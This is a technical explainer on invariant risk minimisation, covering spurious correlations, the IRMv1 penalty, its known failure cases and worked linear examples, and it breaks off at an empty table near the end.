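# Invariant Risk Minimisation: why it works in low dimensions and struggles as the number of covariates grows

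## Learning from several environments, and what dimension means

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a machine-learning method for building predictors that keep working when conditions change. It uses training data from several settings, such as different countries or years, and is designed to keep only the relationships that hold in all of them. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as an alternative to ordinary training, which pools the data and minimises the average error. IRM recovers the right relationship in some small problems, but its record on large ones is weaker. In *Against All Likelihood* (2026), Lopez-Paz, one of IRM's four inventors, describes the evidence that it beats ordinary training as limited.

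### The cow on the beach

The standard example is a set of photographs of cows and camels, in which most of the cows stand on green pasture and most of the camels on sand. A neural network learns to tell the two apart with very few errors, but then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a beach because it has learned to label green landscapes "cow" and beige landscapes "camel".

The example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, in which Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran photographs of cows through a commercial image tagger. For a cow in an alpine pasture, the tagger returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal. Their main evidence came from camera traps, motion-triggered cameras fixed in one spot, so each camera's background hardly changes. A classifier trained on ten locations got 19.06% of new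 images wrong at those locations and 41.04% at nine others. Cropping each picture to the animal cut the two error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the second was still more than double the first. The background is therefore probably only part of the problem, since lighting and camera angle also differ between locations.

*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) gives a similar warning about CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text. A drop in accuracy on unusual backgrounds does not show that the model was using the background, because many of the errors come from confusing similar classes. Still, the problem did not end with the networks of 2018. According to *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), current vision-language models may still rely on the background when the object is missing or ambiguous.

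### Why ordinary training learns the background

Some vocabulary makes the failure easier to pin down. A covariate is an input variable that helps to predict the outcome. In the photographs the covariates are the pixel values, written together as X, and the outcome Y is the animal. An environment is a setting that supplies data with its own distribution, for instance one country's photographs. The risk of a predictor f in environment e is its expected loss there:

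Rₑ(f) = E[ℓ(f(Xₑ), Yₑ)]

where ℓ measures how bad a prediction is. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the f with the lowest average loss on the pooled data.

Arjovsky and colleagues imagine two countries, one where 80% of cows stand on grass and one where 90% do. Suppose that cows and camels are equally common, that camels stand on sand at the same rates, and that each country supplies half of the photographs. The rule "green means cow" is then right 85% of the time overall. Suppose also that the animal's shape, which is hard to make out in many of the pictures, gives the right answer 75% of the time in both countries, whatever the background. When background and shape disagree, the background is right more often in the pooled data, so the predictor with the fewest training errors follows it. In a third country, where only 10% of cows stand on grass and 10% of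 camels on sand, that predictor is right 10% of the time, while shape is still right 75% of the time.

The optimiser worked correctly here, because grass was the better clue in the training data. But this explanation depends on shape being an unreliable clue, and Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, found that ERM can fail even when shape is a perfect one. They divided images of handwritten digits into two classes and added a single covariate with two possible values, to imitate a background colour. The digit features alone were enough to separate the classes. As they raised the agreement between colour and class in the training data from 50% (no information) to 100%, accuracy fell steadily on test data where colour always indicated the wrong class.

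Lopez-Paz's hypothesis, which fits this result, is that a network quickly learns a simple pattern that covers most of the training examples, then memorises the exceptions. It would memorise the few training pictures of cows on beaches, which would not help it recognise a new cow on a beach. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) say more simply, in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, that background colour is a very easy signal to use and that using it barely hurts the training loss.

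### Keeping the environments apart

Machine-learning practice usually removes the information that would show that the grass is a bad clue. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. The digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers. Shuffling makes the test easier, but it destroys the record of what changes from one writer to the next. IRM needs that record, so it keeps the environments separate. Let m be the number of training environments.

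A covariate is invariant if it has the same relationship to the outcome in every environment. It is spurious if it predicts the outcome in training but that relationship changes between environments. In the example, a green photograph shows a cow with probability 0.8 in the first country and 0.9 in the second, so greenness is spurious. Features, which are quantities computed from the covariates, such as the outline of an animal, can also be invariant or spurious.

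The aim is good prediction in environments that nobody has sampled yet, which researchers call out-of-distribution generalisation. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, gives the case of data from ten countries and a predictor that has to work in all the others too. Arjovsky and colleagues express the aim as a worst-case risk:

R_OOD(f) = max Rₑ(f), over all environments e, seen and unseen.

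The grass rule has error rates of 20%, 10% and 90% in the three countries above, so its worst case is 90%, compared with 25% for the shape rule. ERM selects the grass rule because it minimises the average error over only the first two countries.

Minimising the worst error over the training environments instead would not help, because grass is wrong at most 20% of the time in those two countries, which still beats shape. More generally, Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, under standard regularity conditions, a solution to this kind of robust training is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the training errors. Reweighting the two countries gives no information about what happens in the third. IRM therefore also requires one final predictor to be optimal in every training environment at once.

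### Why a stable relationship may hold elsewhere

A correlation that results from how people gathered data in one place will probably change elsewhere. If a correlation holds under several different conditions, a plausible reason is that whatever produces it does not depend on those conditions, in which case it has a good chance of holding under the next change too.

This inductive assumption can fail. If cows stood on grass 80% of the time in both training countries, greenness would look as stable as shape. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) states that IRM can succeed only if the spurious correlations vary across the training environments while the useful relationships stay the same.

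The theory behind IRM makes the bet more precise by borrowing from the study of causation. A structural equation model is a list of equations, each of which sets one variable from its direct causes plus some random noise. A small one is

Y ← X₁ + noise
X₂ ← Y + noise

where X₁ might be rainfall, Y a farm's harvest and X₂ the grain in its barn. An intervention replaces one or more of the equations, for example by emptying the barn so that X₂ is always zero. Each environment is then the same system under a different intervention.

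The key assumption is that no intervention changes how the outcome responds to its causes. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) assumes that the distribution of the outcome, given all its direct causes, stays the same when the other variables change. Arjovsky and colleagues make a slightly weaker assumption, that the average outcome given its causes stays fixed but the amount of noise around it may vary within a finite range.

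Under that assumption, a predictor that uses only rainfall works in every environment and has a finite worst-case risk. Putting any weight on the barn makes that risk unbounded, since some environment sets X₂ to a million while the harvest stays the same. In Bühlmann's general version for linear models, the coefficients that minimise the worst-case squared error are the causal ones, provided that environments neither act directly on the outcome nor change the mechanism that links it to the covariates.

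Inferring causes from invariance is harder, and Bühlmann notes that it usually takes very many environments or extra assumptions. Peters and colleagues give an extreme case in which all the environments are identical and the data are Gaussian, so every subset of the covariates passes as invariant. An invariant covariate also doesn't have to be a cause. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021) includes a problem in which the outcome generates the invariant covariates in the same way in every environment. The predictor with the best worst-case performance uses these covariates even though they are effects of the outcome.

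Photographs add a difficulty because pixels do not cause one another. Arjovsky and colleagues reason that the causal relationships are among the things photographed, and that a method has to recover something close to those things before it can look for invariance. The representation, a function written Φ, is meant to do this by turning the covariates into the features that the final predictor uses.

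### Four quantities called dimension

Claims that IRM struggles "in high dimensions" can refer to at least four different numbers:

- d, the number of measured covariates;
- k, the number of spurious dimensions, meaning separate quantities whose relationship to the outcome changes between environments;
- the number of parameters in the representation Φ;
- d/n, the ratio of covariates to samples, where n is the number of samples per environment.

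The first two can differ greatly even for a small colour image. Coloured MNIST, the best-known test of IRM, consists of handwritten digits coloured red or green, and the colour predicts the label more strongly in some environments than in others. An image of 28 by 28 pixels with three colour channels has 28 × 28 × 3 = 2,352 covariates. But *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) points out that such an image holds the same information as the uncoloured digit plus one colour variable. Switching the digit from red to green changes many covariates at once, but a single bit controls all of these changes, so d is 2,352 and k is 1.

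No individual covariate in this image is purely spurious. The red value of a central pixel, for example, depends on both the digit's shape and its colour. However, a simple calculation can still recover the colour from the sign of the total red value minus the total green value.

The table gives the four quantities for this image, for the same image at twice the height and width, and for the default test problems of Aubin and colleagues. The sample sizes for the images are illustrative. The parameter counts assume that Φ is a d × d matrix, as in the linear theory of Arjovsky and colleagues. A neural network could have far more or far fewer parameters.

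| Problem | d | k | Parameters in Φ | d/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour image, 28 × 28, n = 1,000 | 2,352 | 1 | 5,531,904 | 2.4 |
| Colour image, 56 × 56, n = 1,000 | 9,408 | 1 | 88,510,464 | 9.4 |
| Test problems of Aubin and colleagues, n = 10,000 | 10 | 5 | 100 | 0.001 |

The sharper image has four times as many covariates but the same number of spurious dimensions. The test problems have far fewer covariates than either image, yet five times as many spurious dimensions. Other kinds of data can have many of both. Bühlmann describes predicting when a plant will flower from the activity of 21,326 genes. Each of those covariates is a separate measurement, and k could be in the thousands.

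This distinction affects IRM's guarantees. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski object that the original guarantee could require as many environments as there are covariates, which is far too many for images. They restate the problem in terms of the spurious dimensions alone. The colour image has thousands of covariates but only one spurious dimension.

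It does not follow that d is harmless whenever k is small. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, studied a linear model with Gaussian data, in which the task is to find the invariant part of the covariates. When the environments are diverse enough, the best squared error that any method can guarantee is proportional to

k(d − k) / (nm).

With k = 1 this is (d − 1)/(nm), so reaching the same accuracy with four times as many covariates takes about four times as many samples. The colour image does not fit the linear model exactly, but the formula shows how extra covariates can increase the number of samples needed even when they add no spurious dimension. The number of environments also affects whether they are "diverse enough", because they generally have to vary the spurious part of the data in every direction.

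The statement that IRM gets worse as covariates are added combines several claims. More covariates may bring more spurious dimensions, which require more environments. They may also leave the sample too small, or give Φ so many parameters that a good solution becomes hard to find. In some cases they may do no harm.

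## The objective and the version used in practice

Arjovsky and colleagues write a predictor as the representation Φ followed by a final predictor w, which turns the features into a prediction. They say that Φ elicits an invariant predictor across a set of environments if a single w is optimal on top of it in all of them:

w minimises Rₑ(w̄ ∘ Φ) over all w̄, for every environment e

Here w̄ stands for any candidate final predictor, and w̄ ∘ Φ means w̄ applied to the output of Φ.

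With squared error or cross-entropy (the usual loss for classification), the best w depends only on the average outcome at each value of the features. The definition then requires examples with the same features to have the same average outcome in every environment where those features occur.

In the cow example, a representation that keeps only the background fails because grass is a more reliable sign of a cow in one country than in the other, so the best w differs. Keeping both shape and background also fails, because a cow-shaped animal on grass is a cow with probability 0.92 in one country and 0.96 in the other. Shape alone passes because it is equally reliable in both.

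A representation that throws everything away passes too, because half of the animals are cows in each country. Invariance alone is therefore not enough, and IRM looks for the invariant predictor with the lowest training error:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w
subject to: w minimises Rₑ(w̄ ∘ Φ) over all w̄, for every training environment e

Shape is wrong 25% of the time and the empty representation 50%, so IRM selects shape.

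This is a two-level problem, because each constraint contains an optimisation problem. Checking a single Φ requires finding the best final predictor separately in each of the m environments. Training a neural network changes Φ thousands of times, and these m problems have to be solved again after each change. Each constraint is also either met or not met, so it gives gradient descent no direction for improving a Φ that fails it.

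### From a constraint to a penalty

Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace the constraint with a penalty:

Σₑ [ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) + λ D(w, Φ, e) ]

D measures how far w is from optimal in environment e, and the penalty weight λ ≥ 0 sets how much that counts against training error. To find a suitable D, they start with squared error and a linear w, for which least squares gives the best final predictor exactly:

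wₑ = E[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹ E[ΦY]

In this formula Φ is the column of features, ᵀ turns a column into a row, and the averages are over environment e.

The squared distance ‖w − wₑ‖², an obvious choice for D, behaves badly near the right answer. In the earlier example, rainfall X₁ causes the harvest Y, and the harvest fills the barn X₂. Let rainfall and the noise in the harvest both have variance 10, and let the noise in the barn have variance 1. Let the features be X₁ and c·X₂, where c sets how much weight the representation gives X₂; the right representation has c = 0. Fix w at (1, 0), which predicts that the harvest equals the rainfall.

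The best coefficients on X₁ and X₂ are 1/11 and 10/11. Multiplying the second feature by c changes its least-squares coefficient to 10/(11c), which grows without limit as c approaches zero. But at c = 0 the feature is gone, so the best predictor uses rainfall alone and the distance drops to zero.

| c | Squared distance ‖w − wₑ‖² | Violation of the normal equations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 10,000 |
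| 1 | 1.65 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 83.5 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 8,265 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gradient descent on the squared distance would push c away from zero, making the predictor rely more on the barn. Arjovsky and colleagues found that even severe regularisation of the least-squares step did not fix this.

Their remedy is to avoid inverting the matrix. The best coefficients satisfy the normal equations, E[ΦΦᵀ]wₑ = E[ΦY], so one can measure how badly w violates them:

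D(w, Φ, e) = ‖E[ΦΦᵀ]w − E[ΦY]‖²

The expression inside the bars equals E[Φ(wᵀΦ − Y)], the average product of each feature with the prediction error. If that average is not zero for some feature, the final predictor could use the feature to reduce its error. In the example, the penalty is 100c², which is smooth and has its minimum at the right answer, c = 0.

Khezeli, Blaas and colleagues (2021), in *On Invariance Penalties for Risk Minimization*, attribute the problem to the matrix E[ΦΦᵀ], which becomes close to singular when c is very small or very large. The new penalty multiplies w − wₑ by this matrix, which keeps the penalty from blowing up but can also make it small when invariance is violated. At c = 0.01 the penalty is only 0.01, even though the features still contain all the information from the barn. A final predictor that gave the second feature a large enough coefficient would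 cut the squared error from 10 to 0.91.

Khezeli and colleagues propose multiplying by the square root of the matrix instead, which makes the penalty equal to the avoidable error. With w held at (1, 0), the penalty is 9.09 for every nonzero c. This measures the violation correctly, but because the penalty is constant along this path, gradient descent has no slope to follow. Their full method instead recomputes the best w for the pooled data as Φ changes.

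### Why the final predictor can be the number 1

Another problem appears if training adjusts both Φ and w. Halving every feature and doubling w leaves the predictions unchanged but divides the normal-equation penalty by four. By repeating this rescaling, training could bring the penalty arbitrarily close to zero without making the predictor any more invariant.

The same freedom offers a way out. Any invertible change to the features can be undone in w, so one can fix w at a convenient non-zero value and leave all the learning to Φ. Arjovsky and colleagues let Φ output a single number, the prediction itself, and fix w at the scalar 1.0. The result is IRMv1, the version that people use in practice:

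minimise over Φ: Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ ‖∇_{w | w=1.0} Rₑ(w·Φ)‖² ]

- Φ is now the whole predictor, for example a neural network that maps an image to a score.
- Rₑ(Φ) is its average loss in training environment e, as in ordinary training.
- w is a dummy multiplier that never moves from 1.0.
- ∇_{w | w=1.0} Rₑ(w·Φ) is the rate at which the loss in environment e would change if one began to scale all the predictions up.
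- λ is the penalty weight. At λ = 0 the method is ERM, and larger values enforce invariance more strictly.

A positive derivative means that smaller predictions would fit that environment better, and a negative one means that larger predictions would. The penalty is zero only if multiplying all predictions by a common factor would not improve the fit in any environment. Khezeli and colleagues show that, for squared error, this penalty equals the normal-equation penalty up to a constant factor of four. The gradient form also works with other convex losses such as cross-entropy and needs no inner optimisation.

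For squared error the loss with the multiplier is Rₑ(w·Φ) = E[(wΦ − Y)²]. Its derivative with respect to w is 2E[(wΦ − Y)Φ], so at w = 1 the penalty is

4 (E[(Φ − Y)Φ])²

This is zero exactly when

E[(prediction − outcome) × prediction] = 0.

The rule "harvest equals rainfall" satisfies the condition for any variances, because its error is the noise in the harvest, which is independent of rainfall. A rule that predicts from the barn alone fails the condition because the best multiple of X₂ changes between environments. It is 0.952 when rainfall and harvest noise have variance 10, and 0.976 when they have variance 20, so any fixed non-zero multiple leaves a penalty in at least one environment.

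It may seem surprising that a single multiplier can stand in for a whole vector of final coefficients. Theorem 4 of Arjovsky and colleagues justifies this for linear predictors. Write the prediction as vᵀX, where v holds one coefficient per covariate, and let Rₑ(v) be convex and differentiable. The theorem says that v can be split into a linear representation and a linear final predictor that is optimal in every environment if and only if

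vᵀ∇Rₑ(v) = 0 for every environment e.

By the chain rule, the left side is the derivative in the IRMv1 penalty. With squared error, it equals 2E[(vᵀX − Y)·vᵀX], so the condition is the same as the one above.

The proof starts with Φ fixed. Changing w then moves the coefficients within a linear subspace that contains v. If v has the lowest error in that subspace, the gradient at v is perpendicular to the subspace, and so to v. For the converse, suppose that v is perpendicular to the gradient in every environment, and let Φ output the single feature vᵀX. Then w can only rescale this feature, and since the error has zero slope in that direction at w = 1, w = 1 is optimal in every environment.

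A search over one-dimensional representations therefore covers every linear invariant predictor. The theorem also gives only one equation per environment, regardless of the number of covariates d, which matters a great deal when d is large.

### Estimating the penalty from minibatches

Neural networks usually train on minibatches, small random samples of the data, and squaring a gradient measured on one minibatch gives a biased estimate of the penalty. If ĝ is the measured gradient and g the true one, the average of ĝ² is g² plus the variance of ĝ. For a perfectly invariant predictor, g = 0. If its gradient has variance 4 across examples, the penalty measured on minibatches of 100 examples would still average 0.04. With a large λ, training would distort the predictor to reduce this noise.

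Arjovsky and colleagues instead draw two independent minibatches from the same environment and multiply their gradients. The sampling errors are independent, so the average of the product is exactly g². A single estimate can be negative when the two gradients have opposite signs, but the errors cancel over many steps.

The brief sample code in "Invariant Risk Minimization" shuffles an environment's examples, splits the losses into even and odd positions, differentiates each half's average with respect to the dummy multiplier, and multiplies the two results. The demonstration has four covariates and two environments and runs for 50,000 steps. It multiplies the training error by 0.00001 and leaves the penalty unscaled, which is equivalent to setting λ = 100,000. Choosing λ is difficult, and so is minimising the objective, which is not convex.

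### What the linear version lets through

The original definition lets w be any function, whereas IRMv1 tests only linear ones, and Arjovsky and colleagues knew that this could matter. For example, a representation that always outputs zero passes the linear test, because every multiple of zero is zero, even when the average outcome is not zero and a constant prediction would do better. They expected the training-error term to rule out such cases, but left open whether the two terms together would rule out every non-invariant predictor.

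Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, compare full IRM with IRMv1. For squared error, full IRM requires that in every environment, the average outcome is o whenever the prediction is o, which gives one condition for each value the predictor outputs. IRMv1 requires only that E[oY] = E[o²] in each environment. This is a single condition on overall averages, so predictions that are too high in some cases can offset predictions that are too low in others. Both sides of the equation can also change between environments, so satisfying it in all of them does not mean that anything has stayed constant.

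Kamath and colleagues proved that every predictor that satisfies the full version also satisfies the linear version, then found a simple problem in which additional predictors satisfy the linear version. The problem is Coloured MNIST reduced to two binary covariates. The outcome Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. X₁, which stands for the digit's shape, has the opposite sign to Y with probability α in every environment. X₂, which stands for its colour, has the opposite sign to Y with probability β, which varies between environments.

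With the original Coloured MNIST settings (α = 0.25, with β = 0.1 and 0.2 in training), both versions learn the same predictor, 0.5·X₁. Its loss, measured as half the squared error, stays at 0.375 when β rises to 0.9. ERM relies on colour and has a loss of 0.985 in that environment, worse than the 0.5 from always predicting zero.

Kamath and colleagues then made shape a more reliable predictor, setting α = 0.1, with β = 0.2 and 0.25 in training. The table shows the size of each prediction and the loss in each environment. The sign of each prediction always matches that of X₁.

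| Method | Prediction when X₁ and X₂ agree | When they disagree | Loss, β = 0.2 | Loss, β = 0.25 | Test loss, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Linear IRM learns a predictor that relies on colour more than ERM's does and performs worse than ERM's when the colours change. It selects this predictor over the correct one because both have zero penalty and the incorrect one has the lower training loss.

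When the two covariates agree, linear IRM predicts 0.96, but the true average outcome is 0.95 in the first training environment and 0.93 in the second. When they disagree, it predicts 0.29, and the true averages are 0.38 and 0.50. Full IRM rejects this predictor because the averages differ between the environments. Linear IRM accepts it because the errors, weighted by the prediction and by how often each case occurs, cancel in both environments. They also cancel in the test environment, where the true average is 0.00 when the covariates agree and 0.98 when they disagree.

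Léon Bottou, one of IRM's inventors, supplied the algebra that explains this. Write the predictor as w₁X₁ + w₂X₂, and let a = 1 − 2α and b = 1 − 2β, which are the average products of X₁ and X₂ with Y. The zero-penalty condition becomes

w₁² + w₂² + 2w₁w₂ab = w₁a + w₂b.

Subtracting one environment's equation from another's gives 2w₁w₂a = w₂. Either w₂ = 0, which gives the correct predictor aX₁ or the zero predictor, or w₁ = 1/(2a) and w₂ = ±√(1/2 − 1/(4a²)). With α = 0.1, the second solution has w₁ = 0.625 and w₂ = ±0.331, and the positive sign gives the predictor in the table.

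Those last two solutions do not depend on b, so they have zero penalty for every value of β. Adding environments of the same kind therefore cannot eliminate them, and linear IRM selects the same predictor no matter how many environments with β below 0.28 it is trained on. The solutions exist only if a² is above 1/2, which for a useful shape signal means α below about 0.146. The original Coloured MNIST has α = 0.25, so it does not show the problem.

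Raising λ from zero to infinity moves IRMv1 smoothly from the ERM solution to the linear IRM solution. This makes the result worse here, because the weight on colour rises from 0.25 to 0.33. Kamath and colleagues found the same kind of failure with logistic loss when α is below 0.077.

All three trained predictors have the sign of X₁, so each misclassifies 10% of examples in every environment. They differ only in confidence, which limits the harm. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on Coloured MNIST images with these settings, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss, whereas IRMv1 had done much better under the original settings. IRMv1's disadvantage was clearer in networks that processed colour and shape separately, which are closer to the two-covariate problem, and clearest in a reversed task where colour was the invariant covariate.

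Huh and Baidya found the same pattern in a regression problem with one invariant feature, one spurious feature and two environments. In each environment, the predictors with zero penalty form an ellipse, and the two ellipses cross at four points. These points are the correct predictor, the zero predictor and two predictors that are not invariant. One of the non-invariant predictors has a lower training loss than the correct one.

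One proposal is to require E[oY] to be equal across environments instead. In the two-covariate problem, E[oY] is w₁a + w₂b, which is the same for different values of b only if w₂ = 0, so the bad predictor gets no weight. However, the analysis behind this proposal assumes that the distribution of outcomes is the same in every environment. In the harvest example it is not, and the correct rule fails the test because E[X₁Y] is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other.

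Allowing w to be any function would close the gap between the two versions, but it would not guarantee that IRM picks the best invariant predictor. Kamath and colleagues built a second problem with two invariant predictors, each using a different covariate. The first has a loss of 0.47 in every environment. The second has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ varies between environments from −1/6 to 1/3. If θ is negative in all the training environments, full IRM picks the second predictor, whose loss in other environments can approach 0.5, the same as always predicting zero.

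### Other penalties with the same aim

Risk extrapolation compares the errors themselves. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, add up the training errors and penalise their variance across environments:

Σₑ Rₑ + β·Var(R₁, …, Rₘ)

β is a penalty weight, unrelated to the colour probability above. In the two-covariate problem, the correct predictor, 0.8·X₁, has the lowest loss of all predictors whose losses are equal in both environments. But risk extrapolation goes wrong when some environments are noisier than others. The correct harvest rule has a squared error of 10 in one environment and 20 in another, so the method penalises it for the difference. Krueger and colleagues found in experiments that risk extrapolation did poorly on problems of this kind, where IRM succeeded.

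The variance penalty did better than IRM on versions of Coloured MNIST in which the mix of digits or shades also changed between environments. But in a search over 340 settings at strong imbalances, it beat chance in only 2% to 24% of trials, while IRM never did. The guarantee for linear models assumes three different interventions on every covariate, which takes 3d environments for d covariates if each environment intervenes on only one. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) considered the theory behind the penalty inadequate and proposed a slightly different penalty in *Risk Variance Penalization*.

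*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) returns to the original constraint and drops the restriction to linear w. Each environment has its own final predictor, and the model predicts with their average. Training takes the environments in turn, adjusting each one's predictor to reduce the averaged predictor's error in that environment. At a Nash equilibrium, no environment's error can be reduced by changing its own predictor alone.

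Ahuja and colleagues proved that these equilibria give exactly the invariant predictors, provided that sums and multiples of allowed final predictors are also allowed. If the average were not optimal in some environment, changing that environment's component could make the average optimal there, so the game would not be at equilibrium. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) describes the game as closer to the original problem than IRMv1.

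Reaching an equilibrium is harder, since no known procedure guarantees it for games of this type. On Coloured MNIST, the version with Φ fixed reached 59.9% test accuracy with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, compared with 62.8% and 9.6 points for IRMv1. In the runs Ahuja and colleagues analyse, the model alternates during training between relying heavily on colour and hardly using it. They stop training when the model hardly uses colour, by waiting until training accuracy falls below a threshold they choose after looking at the accuracy curve.

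## Why two environments can be enough in a small problem

The model of rainfall, harvest and barn is Example 1 in Arjovsky and colleagues, and it is small enough to solve by hand. Let s be the variance of both the rainfall X₁ and the noise in the harvest Y:

X₁ ← Gaussian(0, s)
Y ← X₁ + Gaussian(0, s)
X₂ ← Y + Gaussian(0, 1)

The training environments are s = 10 and s = 20. Nothing else changes between them.

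### The coefficients drift

Fitting a predictor aX₁ + bX₂ by least squares takes six averages:

E[X₁²] = E[X₁Y] = E[X₁X₂] = s
E[Y²] = E[X₂Y] = 2s
E[X₂²] = 2s + 1

The normal equations are then

sa + sb = s
sa + (2s + 1)b = 2s

The first gives a + b = 1. Substituting that into the second gives b = s/(s + 1), so a = 1/(s + 1). The table compares this regression with the two that use a single covariate.

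| Covariates used | Coefficients, s = 10 | Coefficients, s = 20 | Squared error, s = 10 | Squared error, s = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| X₂ | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 | 0.909 | 0.952 |

Rainfall and barn are two estimates of the same harvest, one with error variance s and the other with error variance 1. The best combination weights each by the inverse of its error variance, so as s rises, weight moves from rainfall to barn. Only the regression on rainfall alone has the same coefficient in both environments.

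The drift from 0.909 to 0.952 is small, and ERM does not penalise it. On the pooled data, ERM gives a = 0.0625 and b = 0.9375, and this predictor has a squared error below 1 in both environments. In a new environment with s = 0.01, its error is 0.88, while the rainfall rule's is 0.01.

### Solving for zero penalty

For a predictor f = aX₁ + bX₂, the IRMv1 penalty is zero when E[f²] = E[fY]. The averages above give

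E[f²] = s(a² + 2ab + 2b²) + b²
E[fY] = s(a + 2b)

so the condition in each environment is

s(a² + 2b² + 2ab − a − 2b) + b² = 0.

With a single environment, the solutions form an ellipse in the plane of a and b. The ordinary regression for that environment lies on the ellipse and has the lowest error of any linear predictor, so IRM would return it and provide no protection.

Subtracting the equation for s = 10 from the one for s = 20 leaves ten times the bracket equal to zero, so the bracket is zero. Either equation then reduces to b² = 0. With b = 0, the bracket becomes a² − a, so a is 0 or 1.

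Of these two rules, IRM selects the one with the lower total training error. Always predicting zero has a total error of 20 + 40 = 60, and the rainfall rule has 10 + 20 = 30, so IRM selects a = 1 and b = 0. This is the causal rule, and it works for every value of s, including values far outside the range from 10 to 20.

Non-invariant predictors like those Kamath and colleagues found in the two-covariate colour problem do not arise here. All the variables are Gaussian with mean zero, so the average harvest at each value of the prediction follows a straight line through the origin. If the penalty is zero, that line has slope 1 in every environment, as the full definition of IRM requires.

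### Adding more spurious covariates

Suppose that the farm keeps k separate records of the harvest, each equal to Y plus its own independent noise of variance 1. Give them weights b₁ to bₖ, and let B be the sum of those weights. The predictor is now aX₁ + BY plus the weighted noise, and the zero-penalty condition is

s(a² + 2B² + 2aB − a − 2B) + (b₁² + … + bₖ²) = 0.

The same subtraction makes the bracket zero again, which leaves b₁² + … + bₖ² = 0. A sum of squares is zero only if every term is zero, so two environments are enough to remove all the spurious covariates, however many there are.

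It is surprising that two environments can be enough, because two conditions on k + 1 unknown weights would normally leave a (k − 1)-dimensional set of solutions. Here the two surfaces touch at two points instead of crossing, because every record's usefulness depends on the same number, s. When s changes, the best weight on each record changes too, so one comparison between environments detects all of these changes.

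Extra invariant covariates do no harm either. Let the harvest be the sum of c independent causes, each of variance s, plus noise of variance s. The subtraction still removes every bⱼ, and it leaves

a₁² + … + a_c² = a₁ + … + a_c.

When c is greater than 1, this has infinitely many solutions. But with the b's at zero, the training error is s[(a₁ − 1)² + … + (a_c − 1)²] + s, which is smallest when every a is 1, and that point satisfies the condition.

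All this depends on the noise in the records staying the same in both environments. If the noise differs between them, adding copies can make IRM fail.

It also matters which number varies. Arjovsky (2021), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, uses a variant in which the rainfall and all the noise terms have variance 1 and the environment sets how strongly the barn responds to the harvest: X₂ = βY + noise, with β = 10 and β = 20 in training. The zero-penalty condition becomes

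(a² − a + b²) + 2b(a − 1)β + 2b²β² = 0.

Arjovsky states that IRM finds a predictor here that works for all β, but two environments leave an extra solution at about a = −0.80 and b = 0.060. Its errors are 1.60 and 0.40, which have exactly the same total as the rainfall rule's errors of 1 and 1. Neither the penalty nor the training error distinguishes the two predictors. At β = −200, the extra solution has an error of about 358, while the rainfall rule still has an error of 1.

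A third value of β forces b = 0, because a quadratic in β that is zero at three different values must have all its coefficients equal to zero. With k records that share the same β, three environments force the weights to sum to zero. Minimising the training error then sets each weight to zero, because weights that sum to zero contribute only noise. The number of environments needed is slightly higher than in Example 1, but it still does not depend on k.

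*Optimization-based Causal Estimation from Heterogeneous Environments* (Yin, Wang and Blei, 2023) introduces CoCo, a method that multiplies each covariate's weight by the derivative of the error with respect to that weight and drives each product towards zero. Each environment therefore gives one condition per covariate, whereas in IRMv1 it gives only one condition in total. In Example 1 with s = 10, CoCo's conditions leave only four points: the zero predictor and the three regressions in the table above. Adding the environment s = 20 eliminates the two regressions whose coefficients change between environments. However, CoCo needs the causes to be among the measured covariates, while IRM can also handle covariates that are mixtures of causes and effects.

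### What a finite penalty weight leaves behind

The solutions so far have exactly zero penalty. IRMv1 only adds the penalty to the training error, with weight λ, and in Example 1 a small weight on the barn adds very little penalty. For a given b, the best choice of a makes the bracket about −0.06b². The condition then misses zero by 0.4b² in one environment and by −0.2b² in the other. The total penalty is four times the sum of their squares, or 0.8b⁴, while the total training error near the rainfall rule falls by about 60b.

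The fourth-power penalty is tiny when b is small, so the minimum of the whole objective is never exactly at b = 0. The remaining weight shrinks only as the inverse cube root of λ, so making it ten times smaller requires a λ a thousand times larger. At λ = 100,000, the setting in the sample code of Arjovsky and colleagues, b is about 0.055, compared with 0.94 under ERM.

Adding copies makes this worse. When k records share a total weight B equally, the sum of the squared weights is B²/k, so the penalty is 0.8B⁴/k². The copies' separate errors average out, and the combined signal becomes a nearly perfect measure of the harvest in both environments. The table shows the total spurious weight that minimises the IRMv1 objective.

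| Number of copies k | Total spurious weight B at λ = 100,000 | λ that keeps B near 0.055 |
|---|---|---|
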